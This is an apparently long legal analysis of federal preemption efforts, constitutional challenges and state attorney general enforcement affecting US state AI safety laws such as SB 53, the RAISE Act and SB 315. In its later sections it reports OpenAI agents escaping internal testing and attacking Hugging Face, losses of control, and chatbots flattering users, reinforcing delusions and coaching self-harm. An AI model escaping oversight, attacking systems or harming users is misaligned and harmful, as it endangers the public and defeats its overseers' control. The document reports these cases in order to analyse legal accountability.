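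California's utilities commission announced on 3 November that the state had accepted the BEAD money. It told the Commerce Department in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration has given the letter little weight. Condition 50 does not cover AI, but it may weaken the same net neutrality law that survived both the FCC and the Ninth Circuit, because a state can agree not to enforce a law in exchange for funding even if no court would strike that law down.

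Trump's order also tells other agencies to review their discretionary grants and determine whether they could require a state with a disfavored AI law to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. Federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, and Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of this is discretionary. Many of these grants probably can't lawfully carry such a condition, though some statutes give agencies wide discretion. Such a promise would especially weaken SB 53, because only California's attorney general can seek its civil penalties.

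### The FCC's disclosure standard

Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This standard is the instrument in the order closest to the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would also bring back a federal reporting duty of some kind, after Trump revoked Biden's less than a year before the order.

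The FCC probably lacks the power to preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act authorizes it to regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, studied the statute and the case law and called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as Bullock reports. The FCC has also failed to override state laws much closer to its usual work. In 2016 an appeals court rejected its attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*.

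The order requires the FCC to begin within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. Commerce has not published the list, so the 90 days have not started.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump wanted the FTC to explain, by March 2026, when this prohibition preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July.

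The FTC assumes that people generally use AI to get accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving them. According to Steptoe, the FTC applies this even when the company does so to obey a state law. The FTC (2026) reasons that a state cannot require what federal law forbids, and concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

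If a state bans racial discrimination by software that ranks job applicants, and a developer adjusts its product to comply, then on the FTC's theory an employer who expected the most accurate possible ranking has been misled. But the developer could obey both laws by telling the employer about the adjustment, which would leave no conflict for preemption to resolve. Bullock made this point before the FTC wrote its statement, and Arnold & Porter (2026) describe the FTC's targets as companies that pursue "undisclosed objectives".

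Colorado's act was a poor example. It covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so Bullock doubts that it required any false output. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had also repealed the act by the time the FTC published the proposal.

The proposal drew objections from groups that often disagree about regulation. TechFreedom (2026), which generally favors lighter rules, had warned in March that the text of Section 5 "preempts no state law." Courts have long upheld state laws on deceptive practices unless they cannot coexist with the federal one. EPIC (2026), a civil liberties group, argued that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with a law passed to protect consumers. A joint comment posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026) objected that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of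 which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. The groups behind it also feared that vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally.

Some of the proposal is uncontroversial. In a comment on TechFreedom's website, Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that the FTC may punish false claims about what they can do. The preemption theory is weaker, and even a final policy statement would not bind courts. The statement would also have little bearing on the frontier AI laws, since publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't change a model's answers.

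### The letter to Utah

The White House has also pressed states without using any legal power. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, was sponsoring HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting the public from severe risks and children from harm. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. In February, the White House told Utah that it opposed the bill and considered it "unfixable", which left Fiefia little to negotiate. The bill died in the state senate.

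Fiefia's bill failed despite its plans for protecting children. Trump's order does direct his advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws, but Bullock had noted that this exception covers only the recommendations to Congress, so it does not restrict lawsuits, grant conditions or letters.

Fiefia's primary victory that June shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a Republican primary. Local voters had many reasons to choose between him and the incumbent, so the result doesn't show that they supported HB 286.

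### What the pressure has changed

Colorado's act, which regulated discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, is the clearest case of a state AI law that stopped operating after federal action. But federal pressure was only part of the reason. xAI brought the lawsuit, and Governor Jared Polis had supported federal preemption to get rid of the act. Colorado might well have rewritten it without that pressure, though perhaps more slowly.

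The evidence is stronger for Utah, where the White House opposed a specific bill in writing and the state senate, controlled by the president's party, then let it die. But many bills fail without White House opposition, and the timing alone cannot show that this one would otherwise have passed.

The evidence that Trump's order led New York Governor Hochul to soften the RAISE Act is even weaker. The timing of her deal suggests a link, but she matched the act to a California law that the leaked draft of the order had attacked. If she had mainly feared Washington, she could have vetoed the act.

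Other states kept passing AI laws. Illinois passed SB 315 five months after the order, and California added its two laws on AI auditors in September. That month 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to protect state authority over AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). But nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. The missing Commerce list may discourage some bills, because a legislator in a state that needs broadband money cannot be sure which laws would put that money at risk.

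In the model of the hedge, this kind of pressure mainly lowers *s*, the chance that a state passes a law at all, and does little to raise *q*, the chance that the federal government blocks an existing one. The drop in *s* is probably largest in Republican states. A future president could revoke Executive Order 14365 in a day, but Utah would still lack the law it failed to pass in 2026.

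## Could courts strike down state AI laws on constitutional grounds?

Courts can strike down a state AI law even if Congress and the president do nothing, because the Constitution limits what states may do. Any company the law covers can sue to enforce those limits, and its lawsuit doesn't end when a new president takes office. Opponents rely mainly on constitutional rules about interstate commerce, free speech and foreign affairs. Free speech challenges are the most serious threat to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because those laws work largely by requiring companies to disclose information.

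### Interstate commerce

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit the Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Courts almost always strike down a law that favors in-state businesses over outside competitors. If a law treats both alike, judges applying *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) ask whether its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

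Critics of state AI laws also argue that a state may not control business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court badly weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. Pork producers sued, reading earlier cases as forbidding any state law whose practical effect was to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that reading. The earlier cases had concerned protectionist laws, such as one in Connecticut that tied local beer prices to prices in neighboring states.

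The justices split over the *Pike* test. Five rejected the producers' claim, but five also thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in both groups, because she saw a substantial burden but believed judges could not weigh it against the law's benefits. A *Pike* claim is therefore still possible, but it would be hard to win against SB 53. The act treats Texas and California developers the same. Writing a framework and filing reports costs a large developer little, and the act is meant to prevent mass deaths. Business groups have already lost a similar argument against SB 261, a California law on climate risk reports. A district court dismissed their claim that the law regulated conduct outside the state, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

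*Ross* leaves room for a challenge to SB 53. California's pork law applied only to sales within the state, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere. SB 53 is not limited to activity in California. If a company trained a frontier model in Seattle and used it only there, it could argue that requiring quarterly summaries of the model's risks regulated conduct with no connection to California. A court could excuse the company from that duty and leave the rest of the act in force. New York largely avoided the problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's proposed emergency shutdown orders would be harder to defend if they turned off a model in all fifty states.

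### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. When a company challenges a disclosure law, the result usually depends on which of three tests the court applies:

- *Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own goods or services. The state needs only a reasonable justification, and the duty must not be unduly burdensome.
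- Intermediate scrutiny applies to other commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The state must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve it, and it usually loses.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add this information. The Court set limits on such requirements in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), after California made licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice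 described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the Court wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied these limits to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state defended the law as a transparency measure, but the court said such a measure does not get lenient review if it forces a company to reveal its opinions on contested subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed.

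More recently, a divided Ninth Circuit panel distinguished facts from predictions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated a company's emissions figures for its own operations and purchased energy as commercial speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied, and they credited studies linking such reporting to emissions cuts of about 7 to 8 percent.

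The judges applied strict scrutiny to the rest and found that it probably failed. SB 253 would also have required companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which the judges considered too remote from a company's own business. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they objected to SB 261 because companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

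### Which duties are most exposed

The duty to publish a safety framework is the part of SB 53 most open to challenge, because it resembles the climate risk reports. A developer's capability thresholds and planned safeguards rest on predictions about uncertain events, and the state chooses which subjects the framework must cover. Catastrophic AI risk is also becoming politically contested. The leaked draft of Trump's order dismissed it as speculative, and a developer that agrees could object to discussing its products in terms of catastrophic risk.

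SB 53 still has better defenses than SB 261, the climate law. A framework mostly describes the company's own tests and safeguards, and the company may explain why it considers a risk remote. California also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show why voluntary disclosure was not enough, which it failed to do for SB 261. For SB 53, the legislature's finding that developers' voluntary frameworks lacked consistent detail provides some evidence. A court would probably uphold the duty, though no reported decision has tested it.

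Transparency reports include both facts and judgments. A model's intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product, which a state can usually require a seller to disclose. Summarizing catastrophic risk assessments takes more judgment, so a court could block that requirement and uphold the other.

Incident reports are much safer. They mostly concern past events, and they go to officials rather than to the public. In the closest precedent, drug manufacturers challenged an Oregon law that made them disclose price information to the state, and they lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2025. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a legal commentary, concludes from the ruling that strict scrutiny applies to government reporting duties only if they require a political or ideological statement. Judge Carlos Bea dissented from the free speech ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of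 Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), arguing that a duty to disclose pricing strategy should fail strict scrutiny. The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

Courts can block a reporting requirement even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. SB 53 also requires confidential assessments of future harm, in the form of quarterly summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models. But those summaries cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the judges in *NetChoice* objected to California making companies judge which speech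 was harmful to children.

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 mainly regulates conduct, because a developer must hire an auditor and open its files. The free speech problem arises when the developer has to publish the results. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of a federal rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa, which required companies to declare certain products "not found to be DRC conflict free", but it left the duties to investigate and audit in place. If a court treated SB 315 the same way, developers would still face audits, though the public might not see the findings.

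The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The appeals court for New York has been receptive to disclosure laws, and in 2001 it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury. The appeals court for Illinois was less receptive in 2006, when it struck down a required sticker for sexually explicit video games because it expressed an opinion. Courts could therefore strike down SB 53 in California while a similar duty survived elsewhere, at least until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

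Free speech doctrine can also favor stricter laws over milder ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the judges in the climate case suggested California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring companies to report on them. By the same reasoning, a state might defend a required safety test more easily than a required risk report. New York made the RAISE Act more acceptable to industry by removing its ban on releasing dangerous models, but the act now relies on the disclosure duties it kept, which are the most open to a free speech challenge. A release ban would also face a First Amendment challenge, though, because developers argue that a model's outputs are protected speech.

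### Foreign affairs and national security

Federal officials often present state AI laws as a threat to the country's position abroad. In a Justice Department statement, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate claimed that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". xAI cites similar federal warnings in its lawsuit against Colorado, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*.

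The best precedent for this argument is *Garamendi*, the case on Holocaust-era insurance, but it depended on formal agreements with foreign governments, and Trump's order on AI involves no such agreements. The Ninth Circuit went somewhat further in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012). It struck down a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers, even though no federal agreement covered their claims. The judges concluded that California was taking a position on foreign policy rather than regulating insurance in the ordinary way.

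Neither theory fits SB 53 well. The law applies to developers from every country on the same terms, and public safety is a traditional state responsibility. It also excludes risks from lawful federal activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Courts have allowed state policies with much closer ties to foreign governments. In 2020, a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's claim that California's joint carbon market with Quebec intruded on foreign affairs.

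A formal agreement could change this. If the president promised another country to keep information about certain AI incidents secret, and a state required developers to publish it, the developers would have a case much closer to *Garamendi*.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The lawsuit with the greatest potential to damage the frontier AI laws challenges a different statute, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would give competitors "a roadmap" to its methods and so take its trade secrets without compensation, according to National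 Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). The company also claimed that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak.

In *xAI v. Bonta*, Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted xAI was entitled to sue, because California would not promise not to enforce the law against it. But he found the company's trade secret claim too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it cannot do the same.

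Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to the free speech claim. He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence its models' views by exposing "biases" in the data. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal found that this language came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from legislators or the act itself.

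xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They also had doubts about the state's position. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force.

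The standard of review the court chooses may matter more than who wins. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which could also endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. California wants a more lenient standard than Bernal used. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports relaxed review on the grounds that accurate information about products helps the public. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but the consequences could be severe.

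A California win on AB 2013 may help SB 53 less than a defeat would hurt it. The judges could uphold AB 2013 because a training-data summary describes facts about a product, as an emissions report describes facts about a factory. They could still treat a safety framework as a prediction, like the disclosures that failed in the climate case.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI act

Colorado's SB 24-205 went beyond disclosure. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes its arguments:

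- Colorado would make xAI alter the training and outputs of its model, Grok, to fit the state's views, and publish statements about bias, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The act reached development outside Colorado, where xAI had no offices.
- Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague to follow.
- The act violated equal protection because it prohibited some unequal treatment but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

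The commerce argument looks weak after *Ross*, at least for systems used in Colorado. The objection to altering Grok's outputs is harder to assess, because the Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects the output of an AI model. But SB 53 doesn't dictate the content of model outputs, so a victory for xAI on that point would have had limited effect on the frontier AI laws.

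The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, explains that the department's own complaint relied on equal protection, alleging that Colorado was both compelling developers to discriminate and allowing them to do so for the sake of diversity. A federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private suits about unequal treatment by race or sex, which may be why the department chose this ground over the interstate commerce argument in Trump's order. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, since none of them treats people differently by race or sex.

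The case paused almost at once when xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then barred penalties for violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado later repealed the act, apparently before any judge had ruled on the constitutional claims. A repeal usually makes a challenge to the old law moot, so xAI would probably have to bring new claims against the replacement.

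### Why developers have not sued over the frontier AI laws

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. Two days after xAI sued over AB 2013, it published a safety framework in which it declared compliance with SB 53. It could write that framework largely from its existing policy, whereas it claimed that the training-data summary required by AB 2013 would expose valuable secrets.

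Other developers have publicly supported state regulation. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August 2026. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic wanted the state to be able to seek court orders against models that pose a serious risk. A company with this position would find it awkward to sue over a milder duty to publish a framework. Developers that dislike the laws can also let xAI pay for the litigation over which free speech test applies. A company that sued and won could also provoke a state into replacing disclosure requirements with direct controls.

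Developers that wait to sue may lose the chance to stop a law before it takes effect. xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, about three months after the state adopted it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long, and the company appealed. A developer that challenged the New York or Illinois law just before 1 January 2027 could meet the same objection. It could still raise the First Amendment as a defense if a state sued it for penalties, so the first ruling on a frontier AI law may not come until an attorney general tries to enforce one.

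## Can attorneys general protect the public with laws that already exist?

State attorneys general don't need a frontier AI law to sue a developer. By late November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, mainly under consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. No state appears to have sued anyone under SB 53. If Congress or the courts removed the frontier AI laws, attorneys general would still have the older ones.

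### What consumer protection law lets a state do

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Most date from the 1960s and 1970s and resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

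A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a business that breaks almost any other law can face a claim under this one.

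Before suing, an attorney general can demand documents and sworn answers from a company, though the company may refuse until a judge orders it to comply. If the state wins, the judge can issue an injunction, make the company return money it gained, and impose a penalty for each violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI defendant. Florida is seeking up to $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

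The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control at OpenAI as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

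Many cases end in settlements that restrict what the company does afterwards. PetSmart had advertised free training for dog groomers but demanded $5,500 from those who did not stay for two years. Crowell & Moring reported that in a 2025 settlement with Colorado, PetSmart paid $225,000, released the affected workers from their debts and accepted an order restricting the practice. If a company breaks such an order, the state can return to court without proving the original case again.

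Texas reached an early settlement of this kind over generative AI in September 2024. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarized patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals, in violation of the state's deceptive practices act. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures and to warn them about harmful uses of its products. The case suited consumer law because Pieces had given paying customers a specific number that investigators could check.

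### Chatbots, children and Grok

Attorneys general often write to companies together before any of them sues. In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 warned AI companies about chatbots that flirted with children, as reported in WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). That December, 42 wrote to 13 companies after several deaths they linked to chatbots. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to changes including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). These letters impose no legal duty, but a company that receives one will struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

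In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), the subpoena covered advertising, health data, minors and models' tendency to flatter users.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of shooting eight people, two fatally, at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company ignored warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The complaint includes claims under the state's deceptive practices act and claims of negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance.

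Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI promoted it as suitable for young people. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections for minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court appears to have ruled in any of the nine suits on whether OpenAI broke the law.

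These suits go beyond children's safety. The eight states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which cites Reuters. SB 53 contains no such restriction.

In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI after people used its Grok model to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Within days, he sent the company a letter ordering it to stop. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) relies on criminal as well as civil law, since creating or distributing sexual images of children is a crime. That October, Bonta still listed the investigation among his office's AI work but mentioned no lawsuit or settlement with xAI.

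### Lawsuits over AI agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave attorneys general a reason to investigate how OpenAI develops its models, as well as how it sells them. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

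Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought the most drastic remedy. On 28 September he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. In his motion, he cited OpenAI's own calls for regulation, claiming that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

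Bonta's November lawsuit was the first by a state specifically over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The suit shows how a general law can cover conduct that a specific one misses. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, so Bonta could sue over an attack with no known casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

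His other claim, public nuisance, requires only serious interference with the safety or comfort of a considerable number of people, so he wouldn't have to show that there was a customer or a false statement. Courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to make old houses safe. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to opioid marketing and threw out a $465 million judgment. Applying nuisance law to software tests that might someday disable a hospital would stretch it further, although Bonta can cite the attacks on Hugging Face and other systems as evidence that the risk is more than hypothetical.

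Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring of agents, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but the complaint describes the response as little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow it had briefed Bonta's office several times. If the two sides settle early, the public may never see the evidence.

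### Is it deceptive to break a published safety framework?

A developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may have deceived the public. The FTC has applied this reasoning to privacy policies since the late 1990s and has sued companies for breaking promises that no law had required them to make. States have brought similar cases. In 2022, Google paid 40 states $391.5 million to settle claims that it had misled users about how it tracked their location.

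Safety frameworks are a harder case, partly because few customers read them. A company could argue that a technical document about biological weapons has never influenced anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. California's courts might not accept that. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a suit over statements Nike had made, many in press releases and letters, about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to persuade people to buy its products. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without deciding it.

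It is also difficult to prove that a broken promise was deceptive. If a company intends to keep a commitment in January and abandons it in June, its January statement was not a lie. The state would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that leaving the framework online amounted to telling people the company still followed it.

Ambiguity, however, may hurt a developer more in a deception case than under SB 53. The FTC holds a seller responsible if a reasonable consumer could read its claim in a way that is false, even if another reading is true. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its framework ambiguous. That defense would be weaker if a state could show that reasonable customers had read the framework as promising the missing safeguards.

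The closest test so far is California's suit, in which Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, the Associated Press reports. The state says the company assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. Those are claims about current practice, which are easier to prove false than promises about the future. No court has ruled on them.

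California's attorney general doesn't need this theory against large developers, and New York's won't once the RAISE Act takes effect, because both states' frontier laws penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks. The theory would be most useful in states without such a law. Ohio's attorney general, for example, could try to enforce the promises in a framework that a company published to comply with California's law.

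But consumer law punishes companies for false promises without requiring them to make promises at all. If a court struck down the publication requirements in the frontier laws, a developer wary of liability could take its framework offline and replace it with vague statements about caring about safety. A state could then argue that the developer was concealing important facts or acting unfairly, but both claims are harder to prove than a broken promise.

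### OpenAI as a charity

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also object when OpenAI wanted to reorganize, a power that most other attorneys general lacked. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and attorneys general enforce that duty on behalf of the public, which cannot easily do so itself. Both states had this authority over OpenAI because it has its charter in Delaware and its headquarters in San Francisco.

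OpenAI had proposed giving its for-profit business more independence from the nonprofit, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. It then asked them to approve a new plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders' profits. In September, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings warned OpenAI that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025) notes that the two attorneys general could complicate or even halt the reorganization.

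The two attorneys general let it proceed in October 2025 on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business and appoints its directors.
- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
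- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business.

On paper, the committee's power to stop a release goes further than anything in SB 53, which requires a company to withhold a dangerous model only if the company's own framework does. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement with Bonta as binding and says it requires the committee to review each model's safety.

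The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, when there was no release to stop. The state had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed approval. The power doesn't extend to most of the industry, because no charity controls Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that status gives attorneys general no comparable authority over its mission.

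### New York's AI enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI, though other states have AI task forces, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose policy and provide technical expertise to the office's other investigators. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The office was still hiring for the unit six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

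The unit can also use older laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists New York's data security law, the SHIELD Act, among them. If a court blocked the RAISE Act, the same lawyers could continue to investigate developers under these older laws.

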